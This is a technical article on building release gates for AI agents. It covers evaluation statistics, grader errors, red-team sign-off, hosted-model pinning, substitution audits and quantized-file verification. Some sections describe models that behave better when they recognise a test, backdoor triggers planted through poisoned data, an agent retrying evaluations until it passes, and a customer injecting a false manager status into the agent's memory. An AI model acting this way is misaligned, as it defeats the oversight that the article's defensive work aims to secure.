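| Broad knowledge | 51.8 | 50 | 1.5 |
| Reasoning about long stories | 29.4 | 25 | 1 |
| Competition mathematics | 31.2 | 35 | 0.5 |

The article reports a weighted average of 61.4, so the model passes. But the weighted scores add up to 363.6, and dividing by the total weight of 7 gives 51.9, so the gate should have blocked the model. The error is probably in the article rather than the software.

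The model passes in this example despite missing its minimum in science and mathematics, which is reasonable for an assistant that rarely needs either. The same rule is dangerous for safety. Suppose the retailer weights customer service at 80% and refund safety at 20%. An agent that scores 95 for service and 20 for safety averages 80, which would clear an overall threshold of 75. Red Hat (2026) has also published a guide to building collections that mix capability, safety and performance benchmarks.

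The documentation for AgentEvals, a format for defining agent evaluations, includes a "safety gate" rule that avoids this. The evaluation fails if a designated safety check fails, and the other scores are averaged only if that check passes. The retailer should treat its refund check this way.

### Exact checks and statistical checks

Some checks have a definite answer. A script can confirm that the manifest follows its schema, that every tool is on the permitted list, and that the weights are in a format that can't run code. If one of these checks fails, the gate should block the release, and running the check again on the same files should give the same result.

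Other checks estimate how often something happens. An agent that handles a refund correctly once may get it wrong the next time, and no test set contains every message a customer could send. The retailer can only measure a failure rate on a sample and decide how much uncertainty it will accept.

The gate can sometimes replace a statistical check with an exact one. If the payment system rejects every refund without a valid manager's ID, the gate can verify that setting, and the agent's behaviour matters less. Other risks, such as giving a customer's address to a stranger, are harder to reduce to a fixed rule.

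For a statistical check, the retailer also has to define what counts as a trial. GitLab's *How to design a decision-grade pilot for agentic AI* recommends judging the whole task and setting the acceptance criteria before anything runs. Scores for individual steps can be misleading because small failure rates compound. According to Cognizant's *Beyond the agent harness* (2026), a ten-step task with a 95% success rate at each step succeeds only about 60% of the time. A trial for the refund agent should therefore be a complete conversation, including any tool calls.

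### What 300 trials can show

Suppose the agent makes no unauthorised refunds in 300 independent trials. Its true failure rate may still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

> *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

The retailer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. If the rate were higher, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives the approximate upper limit, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

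The trials have to be independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of the same ten requests provide much less evidence than 300 different requests.

Now suppose the retailer's limit is 2% and its gate allows up to 3 failures in 300. This looks strict, because 3 in 300 is only 1%. But an agent that really fails 2% of the time will have 3 or fewer failures in about 15% of runs:

> P(pass) = Σ C(300, *k*) × 0.02^*k* × 0.98^(300 − *k*) for *k* = 0 to 3 ≈ 0.149

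Here C(300, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* trials fail. If the developer may run the evaluation three times and keep any pass, the chance rises to

> 1 − (1 − 0.149)³ ≈ 38%

After ten runs it is about 80%. A person might give up before the tenth run, but a coding agent assigned to get the release through might not.

The retailer should therefore fix the number of trials and retries before the first run, and store both in the check's signed definition. If it allows retries, it should combine the results of all runs. An agent with a 2% failure rate has about a 1.5% chance of failing 9 or fewer times in 900 trials.

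The gate also needs a rule for abandoned runs. EvalHub has a command that cancels a job and can permanently delete it. A developer who sees a run failing could delete it and start again, so developers should not have permission to use this command on the gate's own evaluations.

### Comparing the upper bound with the limit

A better rule compares the limit with the highest failure rate consistent with the results, not with the measured rate. The table shows this upper bound at 95% confidence for 300 trials and a limit of 2%.

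| Failures in 300 | Measured rate | Upper bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% | Pass |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% | Pass |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% | Block |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% | Block |

Version 42 would not have passed under this rule. It failed 6 of 500 trials, a measured rate of 1.2%, and the upper bound on that rate is about 2.4%.

The rule also has a cost. Suppose an agent fails only 0.5% of the time, well within the limit. It will have 2 or more failures in 300 trials about 44% of the time, and the gate will block it. More trials are the best remedy:

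| Trials | Failures allowed | Chance of passing with a true rate of 2% | Chance of passing with a true rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 1.7% | 56% |
| 600 | 6 | 4.4% | 97% |

Doubling the test set nearly eliminates false blocks for the better agent, while the worse one still passes less than 5% of the time. Allowing more failures without adding trials would make both agents more likely to pass.

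### How many checks add up to a false block

A release usually has to pass several checks, and each can block it by mistake. If a sound release has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent checks, the chance that at least one blocks it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the chance of failing each check is 1%, the chance of a block is about 18%. In practice, checks often overlap, so the chance of a mistaken block may be lower.

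Zero-tolerance targets are especially prone to this. *Evaluation-driven development with EvalHub* (Red Hat, 2026) suggests targets for a customer-support agent, including no defensive or dismissive language, as judged by a separate classifier. If that classifier wrongly flags one polite reply in 1,000, a perfectly polite agent will fail a 500-reply test about 39% of the time.

The retailer can start by choosing the highest chance of a false block it will accept for a whole release. To keep that below 5% with 20 checks, each check needs a false-block rate of about 0.25%. Reaching that rate may take more trials than the team can run, so the retailer could let only the serious safety checks block a release and have checks on tone or speed produce warnings. Keeping false blocks rare matters because a developer who sees the gate stop good releases every week will learn to rerun failed checks without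 reading them.

### Different results from the same agent

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can approve a refund in one run and refuse it in the next. Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary of research on agent reliability, reports that safety has improved noticeably but consistency has improved little. Cognizant, citing the Princeton team's tests of 14 models over 18 months, reports that reliability on one customer-service benchmark improved one-seventh as fast as accuracy. A newer model may therefore have a higher average score but still be hard to predict in any one conversation.

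Repeating each test message reveals this variation. An agent that handles a particular message correctly 90% of the time will pass all five of five attempts only 59% of the time. However, five attempts at each of 100 messages are not 500 independent trials, because an agent that fails on a message once is likely to fail on it again. The upper bound has to allow for this, for example by treating each message as one trial that fails if any attempt fails.

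### Errors by the grader

A script can check whether a refund had a valid approval, but it can't easily tell whether a reply was dismissive or revealed too much about another customer. To judge such replies, teams often use a model-based grader, a language model that scores answers against written instructions. In an article on evaluation systems, Red Hat warns that these graders inherit the problems of the models they evaluate.

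A grader's mistakes can make the measured rate too low or too high. Suppose 4% of the agent's replies break the privacy policy, and the grader catches half of them and makes no other errors. The measured rate is 2%. Now suppose another agent breaks the policy in only 0.5% of its replies, and the grader catches them all but also flags 2% of the acceptable ones. The measured rate is about 2.5%, which is higher than the first agent's even though the second agent breaks the policy less often.

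More trials don't correct the grader's errors, because they only produce a more precise estimate of the wrong number. The retailer needs people to label a sample of replies, including some the grader accepted, to measure how often the grader is wrong. It should repeat this whenever the grader's model or instructions change, and list both the model and the instructions as inputs to the check. A grader run by another company may also change without notice.

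The gate also needs a rule for when the grader breaks. Promptfoo, a testing tool, lets users write a test that passes when the agent does not achieve a forbidden goal. If the grader crashes or returns an unreadable answer, Promptfoo counts the test as failed. Without this rule, a broken grader would report no forbidden behaviour and every release would pass.

Combining graders can also weaken an exact check. In an evaluation tool for the publishing system Drupal, every grader counts equally, so four model-based graders outweigh one exact check by four to one. Users can mark a grader as "must-pass" so that failing it is enough to block.

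### Expert review as a signed decision

Some dangers take people to find. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to make the system cause harm, often by adapting their approach to what it does. This could take two weeks for the refund agent, and no CI job can wait that long. The review can instead enter the pipeline as an evidence record that a person signs:

```yaml
check:           expert-red-team
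definition:      sha256:77e0...
context:         sha256:90d1...   # serves customers, can spend money
inputs:
  weights:       sha256:9f2c...
  system_prompt: sha256:e85b...
  issue_refund:  sha256:5d2a...
  permissions:   sha256:a17f...
report:          sha256:b21d...   # full findings, stored separately
max_refund:      50               # condition of approval, in dollars
decision:        approve
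signed_by:       safety-lead
```

The list of inputs is shortened here. The process would work as follows:

1. The developer freezes a candidate, and the pipeline gives the red team a copy that matches the digests.
2. The team tests it and writes a report, including what it didn't have time to try.
3. A named reviewer, who did not build the release, reads the report and signs the decision with a key that the pipeline can't use.
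4. The gate checks the signature, the digests and the record's age, and compares the refund limit with the condition of approval.

Any condition the gate has to enforce needs its own field, because the gate can't interpret a sentence in the report such as "approved for small refunds".

The red team's findings need a different rule from the automated test results. Experts look for weak points instead of choosing prompts at random, so two weeks without a serious finding does not give a precise estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use. But one reliable way to get an unauthorised refund is enough to block the release, even if customers would rarely find it by accident.

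A long review also conflicts with frequent changes. If the developer rewrites the system prompt in the second week, the digests no longer match and the approval won't count. The team can then review just the change and sign a new record, if the policy allows it and the reviewer judges that the earlier findings still apply.

Companies may be growing more willing to keep a person in the process. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on two VentureBeat surveys of companies using autonomous agents. The share expecting to keep human review of production changes for the foreseeable future rose from 20% in July to 42% in August. The surveys drew on separate, self-selected groups, so part of the rise may reflect who answered.

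### How often releases pass and then fail

In a June 2026 survey published as *The agent evaluation gap*, VentureBeat also asked 157 organisations whether an agent or language-model feature had passed their internal evaluations and then failed in front of customers. Half said this had happened in the past year, and a quarter said it had happened more than once. Another 36% reported no such failure, 8% ran no evaluations before deployment, and 6% didn't know. Among the organisations that ran evaluations, about 54% reported a failure.

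In August the figure was 61% of those that run evaluations, according to Plumb. *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) cites an October survey in which 42% of companies that test said testing had missed failures, and only about half of those failures reached customers. The August figure is above the 42% to 52% that Kota gives as the usual range.

These figures support the claim that such failures are common, but they don't establish a precise rate or a trend. The samples are small and self-selected, and the October figure seems to include failures that customers never saw. A company with one failure in 100 releases counts the same as a company with one failure in two releases. The failures also include wrong answers and broken workflows, many of which have little to do with safety.

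### Cases missing from the test set

In the June survey, the most common answer to what most reduced trust in automated evaluation was that results match real-world outcomes poorly (29%). Thoughtworks' *An operating model for enterprise AI agent reliability* describes an example in which a reviewer asked a healthcare agent for readmission rates among certain heart-failure patients. The agent included people on the wrong insurance plan, used an outdated list of diagnosis codes and started the date range a year too early. The evaluation missed all three errors because the database query ran and the answer looked plausible.

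Averages can hide failures as well. Pandey (2026), in *Your ML model passed every test*, gives the example of a model that is 94% accurate overall but 61% accurate on the most valuable group of cases. If only 10 of the retailer's 300 trials involve customers writing in Spanish, seeing no failures among them is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 26% for that group. The retailer needs enough trials in each group that matters, and a separate limit for each.

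Pandey also recommends turning every production incident into new test cases and keeping a few hundred deliberately difficult ones. Once a release passes the gate, it should first run on live traffic without affecting customers, then serve a small share of them, with an automatic return to the old version if results get worse. This catches some problems the test set missed, but the second stage puts a few customers at risk.

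### Models that recognise a test

Even a test set that covers every kind of request may not show how the agent behaves in real use. Research in 2025 and 2026 found that advanced models can often distinguish a test from a real conversation. Some mention in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test, and some behave better when they do. It is hard to tell how much this affects a particular result, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

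The retailer's tests might be easy for the agent to recognise. The test customers may have names like "Test User 14", the order numbers may run in sequence, and every conversation may lead to a suspicious refund request. If the agent is more careful in such conversations, the upper bound of 2% applies only to the tests, and real customers may see a higher rate.

Tests built from real conversations, with personal details replaced, are harder for the agent to recognise as tests. The retailer can also compare the rate of rule-breaking refund attempts in testing with the rate in production. A large gap would suggest that the tests are unrealistic or that the agent behaves differently when tested, and either is a reason to stop relying on the earlier pass.

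### Triggers that never appear in testing

A hidden trigger is a word, phrase or situation that makes a model behave differently, for example by approving any refund when a message contains a certain code. Someone can plant one in a prompt or in the training data. In 2025, researchers used a few hundred poisoned documents to plant a simple trigger in models of very different sizes, though it only made the models produce gibberish.

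Sampling gives no protection against a hidden trigger. A clean run of 300 trials puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for messages like those in the test set. If the trigger is a random string of ten letters, even a test set of a million messages will almost certainly not contain it, but an attacker who knows the string can use it in every conversation. The altered system in the experiment by Su and colleagues passed its ordinary tests because they did not contain its trigger.

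Red-teamers may find a trigger if they have some idea of what to look for, but failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists. The retailer has to rely more on controlling who can change the training data, prompts and templates. A refund cap in the payment system also limits the damage from a trigger that gets through, and the gate can check that cap exactly.

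## When the gate sees only a reference to the artefact

A gate can read the file that sets a refund cap, so it can check the cap exactly. It may not be able to read other parts of a release. Suppose the retailer stops running its own weights and calls a model that another company hosts. The manifest's `weights` line then holds a name instead of a digest, and the hosting company decides which model that name refers to.

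A gate can verify bytes that it reads itself, and it can check who signed a statement about bytes that it can't read. Sometimes it receives only a reference, such as a pointer file, a model name or a server's address. If the reference includes a digest, a later step can fetch the file and compare its digest with the one in the reference. Otherwise, someone can change the content after approval without changing the reference or the manifest.

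### Pointer files

A team that stores its weights outside Git commits a small pointer file in their place. Git Large File Storage (LFS) and DVC both work this way. Apart from a line with the format's version, an LFS pointer to the support agent's weights looks like this:

```
oid sha256:9f2c...
size 140000000000
```

The gate on the main branch receives these few bytes instead of 140 GB. They identify the exact weights, because the first line contains the SHA-256 digest. But a hook that reads only the pointer can't check whether the file in storage matches the digest, or even exists.

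The merge gate should accept the pointer and leave the comparison to the release pipeline, which already hashes the files before promotion. The evaluation service should also hash the file it downloads, since it may otherwise test a different file from the one the pointer identifies. CI jobs don't always download LFS files when they clone a repository, so a script may hash the pointer instead of the weights. Requiring a minimum size for the weights file catches this mistake.

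DVC's pointers also contain a digest, but it is MD5 by default, and attackers can construct two different files with the same MD5 digest. An insider who prepared both files could get the harmless one approved and then swap in the other. An accidental change still alters the digest, so DVC's pointers are adequate against honest mistakes. The manifest needs its own SHA-256 digest of the weights to guard against an insider.

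Some references can point to different files over time, such as the storage path `support-agent/latest` or a model's name on Hugging Face Hub. Without a commit ID, the name normally gives the newest version on the model's main branch, so the publisher can change what the retailer downloads. The gate can reject any manifest in which a downloadable file has neither a digest nor a full commit ID.

### Models called by name

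When another company hosts the model, the gate receives a name and usually has no weights to hash. How much the name fixes depends on the provider's rules. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) and the Gemini release notes from Google (2026) show how misleading the look of a name can be:

| Name | What it refers to | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| `claude-sonnet-4-6` | One fixed version | The serving software, but not the weights |
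| `claude-sonnet-4-5` | The newest dated version of that model | The weights, if Anthropic adds a dated version |
| `chat-latest` | The newest model in ChatGPT | The model; OpenAI changed it four times from June to November 2026 |
| `gemini-flash-latest` | The newest Gemini Flash release | The model, after two weeks' notice by email |
| `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` | A dated preview | The model; Google redirected the name twice in 2025 |

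The two Claude names differ by one digit, but only `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias, a name that the provider can point at a different version. The dated Gemini name is more misleading, because a date suggests a fixed version. Google released that preview in April 2025, pointed its name to a newer preview in May, and redirected it to the stable model in June. A retailer that evaluated the agent in April would have been running it on a third model by July, with no change to the manifest.

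Google's current documentation says that stable models ["usually don't change"](S9) and recommends a specific stable model for most production apps.

 Google gives no such assurance for previews, which it may retire at two weeks' notice.

A provider can also swap the model when it retires a version. In March 2026, Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview and pointed its name to version 3.1. The redirect kept the agent running on a model that the retailer had never tested, whereas an error message would have taken it offline, so this kind of retirement fails open. Microsoft's cloud service lets customers choose whether a deployment moves to each new default version, moves when its current version retires, or opts out of upgrades and stops working at retirement. Opting out is better for an agent that spends money, provided that somebody watches for the retirement date.

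A router, which chooses a model for each request, is even harder to pin. InfoQ (2026) reports on an update to the model router in Foundry, Microsoft's AI platform. Customers on the default settings gained two models they had never evaluated and lost four they might have been using, without deploying anything themselves. Customers who had restricted the router to chosen models did not receive the new ones.

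A model's behaviour can change even when its name stays the same. Anthropic keeps the weights constant but may update its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, which can cause small differences in behaviour. In September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images three days after releasing them, and kept the same names. It advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. If the retailer's customers send photographs of damaged goods, a fix like this can change which refunds the agent grants.

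The best available remedy is to pin everything that the provider allows and record what remains unverified:

```yaml
model:
  provider:     example-ai
  id:           example-model-4-6    # fixed version, not an alias
  auto_upgrade: off
  evaluated:    2026-10-05
  retest_by:    2026-10-12
  basis:        provider statement   # no digest available
```

The gate can compare the ID with a list of fixed versions that the safety team maintains, and reject aliases and unrestricted routers. The retailer should also test again when a relevant entry appears in the provider's changelog. But the changelog won't include changes that the provider hasn't noticed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

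### Testing whether a hosted model has changed

Chauvin and colleagues have developed a cheap test for such changes. It needs only the model's answers to prompts for which two different first words are almost equally likely.

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At temperature 0, a model picks the most probable next token, so most prompts give the same first token every time. If two tokens are nearly tied, small numerical differences between runs can tip the choice either way. A slight change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and one of the tokens disappears. The test works as follows:

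1. Send many very short prompts to the model, three times each at temperature 0, and keep five that give more than one answer.
2. Send each of the five 50 times and record how often each token appears.
3. At every later check, send each prompt three times and measure how far the answers are from the record.

Three answers to one prompt say little by themselves. If two tokens are equally likely, three answers will agree by chance a quarter of the time. The chance that this happens for all five prompts is

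> (1/4)⁵ ≈ 0.1%

An alarm with that rule would still go off by mistake about nine times a year if the retailer checked every hour.

In laboratory tests on nine open models that the researchers had altered slightly, the method achieved an AUC of 0.9. AUC is the probability that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one; guessing would score 0.5. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. At that cost, the next-best method that used only the model's answers reached 0.61.

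The researchers also checked 53 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One matched the public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company that had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. For most of the others, nobody outside the companies knows whether the model changed, so the researchers can't calculate a false-alarm rate for live services. They counted only changes that lasted at least four days, which reduces false alarms but delays the warning.

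The method doesn't work everywhere. In a separate search of 131 endpoints, the researchers found suitable prompts on 78%. GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature, so the retailer could not run the test on it as designed. An alarm also doesn't show whether the new behaviour is dangerous, so the sensible response is to suspend the old pass and rerun the safety evaluation.

### Testing for a cheaper substitute

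A model that never changes may still not be the one advertised. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of companies that resell access to well-known models, found a reseller that advertised GPT-5 at the official price while its answers matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. The study describes several such pricing schemes. The gate can exclude many of these sellers with a list of approved providers, but a provider on the list might still use a cheaper model for one request in ten.

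Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, test for this kind of partial substitution. Their method works only if the auditor has the weights of the advertised model, so it suits open-weight models on other companies' machines. An audit has five steps:

1. Send 200 ordinary prompts to the provider and save the answers.
2. Run the advertised model locally on each answer and calculate how improbable it finds each token.
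3. Combine these values into one score for each answer.
4. Adjust the temperature in the calculation until the scores average about zero. This allows for honest differences in settings, which tend to shift all the answers together.
5. Count the answers that still score above 3, and flag the provider if there are too many.

The score for an answer is

> *z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √(Σ*σ*²)

where the sums run over the answer's tokens. For each token, *s* is its surprisal (a measure that grows as the token becomes less probable), *H* is the surprisal the advertised model would produce on average at that point, and *σ*² is the variance. A score of 3 means that the whole answer is three standard deviations more surprising than expected.

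To set the limit, the researchers generated answers with the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and used the most lenient result. For long answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was 5, so a provider failed if 6 or more of its 200 answers scored above 3.

Across 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate was never higher than 6.9%. When 10% of answers came from a substitute, the audit caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. One audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on a GPU. Weekly audits of the endpoint with the highest false-alarm rate would produce three or four false alarms a year.

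The audit performed worst against the substitute most like the genuine model. When the previous Qwen release came from its developer's own platform and gave long answers under default settings, the audit detected it at most 7% of the time, even when it supplied a quarter of the answers. A clean audit is therefore poor evidence that the provider hasn't substituted an older version. The mixtures were also simulated, and the researchers, who work for a technology company, adapted the competing methods themselves.

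*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) also warns that a dishonest provider could detect specially constructed audit prompts and send them to the genuine model. Using ordinary customer messages for the audit reduces this risk. The very short prompts in Chauvin and colleagues' test would be easy to spot, so that test is better suited to honest providers that make unannounced changes.

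### Agents assembled at run time

Some agents are fully assembled only when a customer starts a conversation. The program may fetch its system prompt from a prompt service, read feature flags (switches that turn functions on or off in running software), get a list of available tools from a server, and load documents and notes from earlier conversations. The gate receives only the addresses of these sources, and their content can change at any time.

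Suppose the retailer's payments team runs the refund tool on its own server and offers it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. When the agent connects, the server sends each tool's name, description and input format, and the model reads them to decide when and how to use the tool. After version 42 passes the gate, the payments team could make any of these changes without touching the manifest:

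| Change on the server | Effect | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The description now recommends refunds for any unhappy customer | The agent offers more refunds | Compare the description's digest |
| The approval field becomes optional | The agent may leave out the manager's ID | Compare the input format's digest |
| The server stops verifying the manager's ID | Invalid refunds go through | Regularly attempt a test refund with a false ID |

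To catch the first two changes, the retailer can store the approved description and input format in the repository and list their digests in the manifest. A proxy program between the agent and the server compares what the server sends with the approved copies and withholds the tool if they differ. This comparison can't detect the third change, because the agent receives the same text as before. The payments server therefore needs its own release gate, and the test refunds should run against production with an account that can't receive money.

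The set of tools can change too. Since 30 October 2026, OpenAI's Agents API has let developers replace the tool list of a session in progress. New function tools and MCP servers take effect the next time the session calls the model. The retailer should reserve this permission for the release pipeline. Otherwise, a developer could add the refund tool during a conversation, hours after the gate approved an agent without it.

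Remote prompts are easier to control, because the agent can request an exact version and check its digest. Ten on-off feature flags give 1,024 possible agents. The retailer can list the approved values in the manifest and treat any other combination as a new release. It can reasonably exempt flags that only switch a tool off, because staff may need to stop refunds immediately.

The retailer can't freeze retrieved documents and memory in the same way, because the agent needs current delivery information. It can control who adds documents, save a snapshot of the index for each evaluation, and retest on a schedule. It should also keep permissions out of memory. If a customer persuades the agent to note that "this customer is a manager", the payment system must ignore the note and look up the person's role itself.

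Another remedy is to approve individual actions, because they stay visible even if the agent's parts keep changing. Wang (2026), in *CAVA*, proposes converting each tool call into a standard record of the tool, the operation, the target, the systems it touches and whether the action is reversible. Software then hashes the record, and a person's approval applies only to that hash, for a limited time. The same request made through a different program should produce the same hash. The approval lapses if the target, the policy, the person or agent acting, or the session changes.

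For the retailer, approval to refund one customer would not cover a refund to another. The retailer would need to add the amount and the digest of the tool's definition, because Wang's basic list of fields includes neither. Wang reports that in a benchmark with 384 variants, the digests stayed consistent when the same action was rewritten, while simple text rules failed. The paper describes a commercial product built on the design, but the benchmark leaves out that product's own software for interpreting actions. The approach also needs a system that can stop an action before it happens, and some agent platforms only report actions afterwards.

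### Signatures that leave files out

A model's signature may be valid but cover only the weights, leaving the chat template, the configuration files or the code around the model unsigned. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, found that verifying the weights is not enough, because templates and settings can also change what a deployed system does.

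The remedy is to sign the whole manifest or folder and to reject any file that the signature doesn't list, because a serving engine may load any file with the expected name. Settings can also come from outside the folder. For example, the command that starts a serving engine may specify a different chat template from the signed one. Admission control should check the start command and environment variables as well as the files.

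### Proving which model ran

Statistical tests provide only indirect evidence about a hosted model. Trusted hardware could provide more direct evidence without revealing the weights. A trusted execution environment is a part of a machine whose memory the processor isolates from all other software, including the tools of the provider's administrators. A provider could use one like this:

1. The provider starts the serving software inside the environment, and the software hashes the weights as it loads them.
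2. The retailer sends a random number, so that the provider can't replay an old report.
3. The processor signs a report containing that number and the digests of the software and the weights. It uses a key that the manufacturer can vouch for.
4. The retailer verifies the signature and compares the digests with the ones from the safety evaluation.

An outside evaluator could run the safety tests in the same kind of environment and publish the score with the weights' digest. If the digests match, the provider is serving the model that the evaluator tested, and the retailer has learned nothing useful about the weights themselves.

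Spoczynski and Melara's GPU hashing software covers only the hashing in step 1. They list the signed report in step 3 as a future capability because it depends on TDX Connect, an Intel technology that would extend the protected environment from the main processor to the GPU. They claim hashing times below one millisecond per gigabyte. That would require the GPU to read more than a terabyte per second, roughly the full memory bandwidth they give for a GPU, so real loads may well take longer. Even slow hashing would delay only the start of the service, not each answer.

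Trusted hardware still requires trust in the manufacturer and in the software inside the environment. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in such environments, and some attacks need physical access, which the provider has. The provider could also let the retailer verify one machine and send customers' messages to another. To prevent this, the software should sign or encrypt its answers with a key that exists only inside the environment.

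A zero-knowledge proof doesn't rely on special hardware. The provider publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a mathematical proof that the committed weights produced that answer from the customer's message. The same method can prove a score on a test set. Generating the proof takes far more computing than generating the answer, so for large models, proofs are more plausible for occasional audits than for every conversation. A proof also can't show that the test set was any good, or that a router didn't add instructions before the message reached the model.

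A cheaper option is to let a trusted auditor hold a copy of the weights. Chauvin and colleagues mention Token-DiFR, a 2025 method that compares a provider's tokens with those from a trusted copy using the same random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. If the provider used a substitute for 10% of answers and the auditor could recognise every one, a random sample of 50 answers would miss the substitution about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). The weights stay hidden from the retailer, but the provider has to trust the auditor with them.

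### When nothing can be verified

For many hosted models, the gate will have no digest, attestation or proof. The safest rule is to refuse the release, which is simple to enforce and gives providers a commercial reason to supply better evidence. But it would rule out most closed models, including some that behave more safely than anything the retailer could run itself. Staff who need such a model will keep asking for exceptions, and the exceptions will become routine.

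Quarantine is useful when the missing evidence can still be obtained. For example, a publisher can sign an adapter, or a vendor can switch from an alias to a fixed version. If a closed model's provider will never release a digest, quarantine has the same effect as refusal but takes longer. The gate should set a deadline, after which somebody has to choose another option.

The retailer could instead accept a statement from a named party, such as the provider or an independent evaluator. The provider knows things that no outside test can reveal, and a contract can make it liable for a false statement. But the provider has a commercial interest in what the statement says, and even an honest provider can be wrong, as the faults at Anthropic show. A useful statement identifies the exact model version, lists which parts may change, commits the provider to giving notice of changes, and has a signature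 and an expiry date. A help page meets few of these conditions, and the provider can edit it. The evidence record should show that the gate relied on a statement, so nobody later mistakes the statement for a verified digest.

Finally, the gate can admit the agent with limited permissions and test it again on a schedule. This limits the damage whether the cause is a changed model, a changed tool or a fault in the evaluation. Suppose the payment system caps the agent's total refunds at $2,000 a day and the safety evaluation runs every seven days. If the model changes just after a test, the agent can pay out at most $14,000 in bad refunds before the next one. Daily testing would reduce this to $2,000 but cost seven times as much.

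Limits make the agent less useful, and managers may raise them after a few quiet months even though the evidence hasn't improved. They also work only for harm that the retailer can cap or reverse. A refund cap doesn't help a customer whose address the agent has given to a stranger. For the refund agent, a fixed version, a signed statement from the provider, a daily cap and weekly tests are a reasonable combination, but the order-lookup tool should return no addresses until the retailer can verify the agent's model.

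## When the deployed model file differs from the signed one

The retailer can avoid the problems of a hosted model by running its own weights, which it can hash and sign. But 140 GB of weights need more memory than most single GPUs have. If an engineer therefore shrinks the file to about 44 GB before deployment, its digest changes, so the signature on the original doesn't cover it.

### How quantization shrinks a model

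Large models commonly use 16 bits per weight, and quantization stores each weight with fewer. Kaya explains in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) that each weight in a 4-bit copy becomes one of 16 values. The copy is about a quarter of the original's size and nearly as capable.

Sixteen values would be too few for a whole model, so the quantizing program divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block its own scale. In a simple version, it stores a whole number for each weight, and the serving engine multiplies that number by the scale. For example, if a block's scale is 0.02, the program stores a weight of 0.137 as 7, and the engine reads it back as 0.14. The scales take up space too, so a popular 4-bit format called Q4_K_M uses about 5 bits per weight, which reduces 140 GB to 44 GB.

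Q4_K_M is a format available in GGUF, the file type used by llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models on ordinary computers. The quantizing program can read a calibration file, which records how much each weight matters when the model processes sample text. It then gives priority to rounding the important weights accurately.

### What each signature proves

If someone converts the 140 GB original after the gate verifies it, production loads a 44 GB file that the gate never checked. That file might come from the wrong version of the agent, or someone might have altered it during the conversion.

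Published models have the same gap. IBM signs all its Granite 4.0 checkpoints on Hugging Face, according to its *Granite 4 bets big on small models*. In its verification instructions, IBM tells users to check that nobody has added, removed or modified any files. A user who converts a checkpoint to 4 bits creates a new file that IBM's signature doesn't cover.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a signature on the smaller, converted file proves who published it but not that it came from the approved weights. Someone dishonest who converts the model can sign an altered copy. The conversion is often done by a third party, so a user may have the developer's valid signature on the large file and a stranger's on the small one, with nothing to connect them.

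### What 198 popular repositories disclose

Ordinary software addresses this problem with reproducible builds, in which an independent person repeats the build from the source code and checks that the result is identical, byte for byte. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, has reproduced over 96% of packages in its tests of one release.

Liu and Tsai asked how many popular GGUF models would allow the same check. In August 2026, they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, excluded two without a weights file, and examined one file from each of the other 198. To pass, a repository had to disclose four things:

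- the full-precision weights
- the version of the quantizing program
- the calibration file, if the publisher used one
- the environment in which someone compiled the program, such as the compiler and the type of processor.

None of the 198 repositories passed. The test measures disclosure, so failing it doesn't mean that a file can't be rebuilt. GGUF has no field for the build environment, so a publisher could fill in every field and still fail. Publishers can put the details in the model card, the page that describes the model, but only 19 cards gave the program's version and none named the compiler. The weights and any calibration file were available for up to 148 of the repositories. A verifier can guess the build environment, rebuild the file and check whether it matches. Liu and Tsai's rebuilds suggest that this would work for at least three of the 198.

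### Rebuilding eight published files

An attempt to rebuild a 4-bit and an 8-bit file for each of four Qwen models, using only the information on the model cards, produced one match out of eight. All eight original files came from one publisher, who discloses more than most.

Liu and Tsai then supplied two settings that the cards left out. The first was the format of each tensor (a table of weights within the model). The card listed only "Q4_K_M", but the publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision. A verifier can read these formats from the published file's header. The second was a compiler setting for floating-point arithmetic, which computers use for fractions.

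With both settings, seven of the eight files matched on x86, the processor family in most servers, and five matched on arm64, the family in recent Macs. The file that failed on both families came from an older version of llama.cpp, which adapts to the exact processor it is compiled on. The other two failures on arm64 came from blocks of zeros, which the two families store as different bytes, so the digests differ even though the values are equal.

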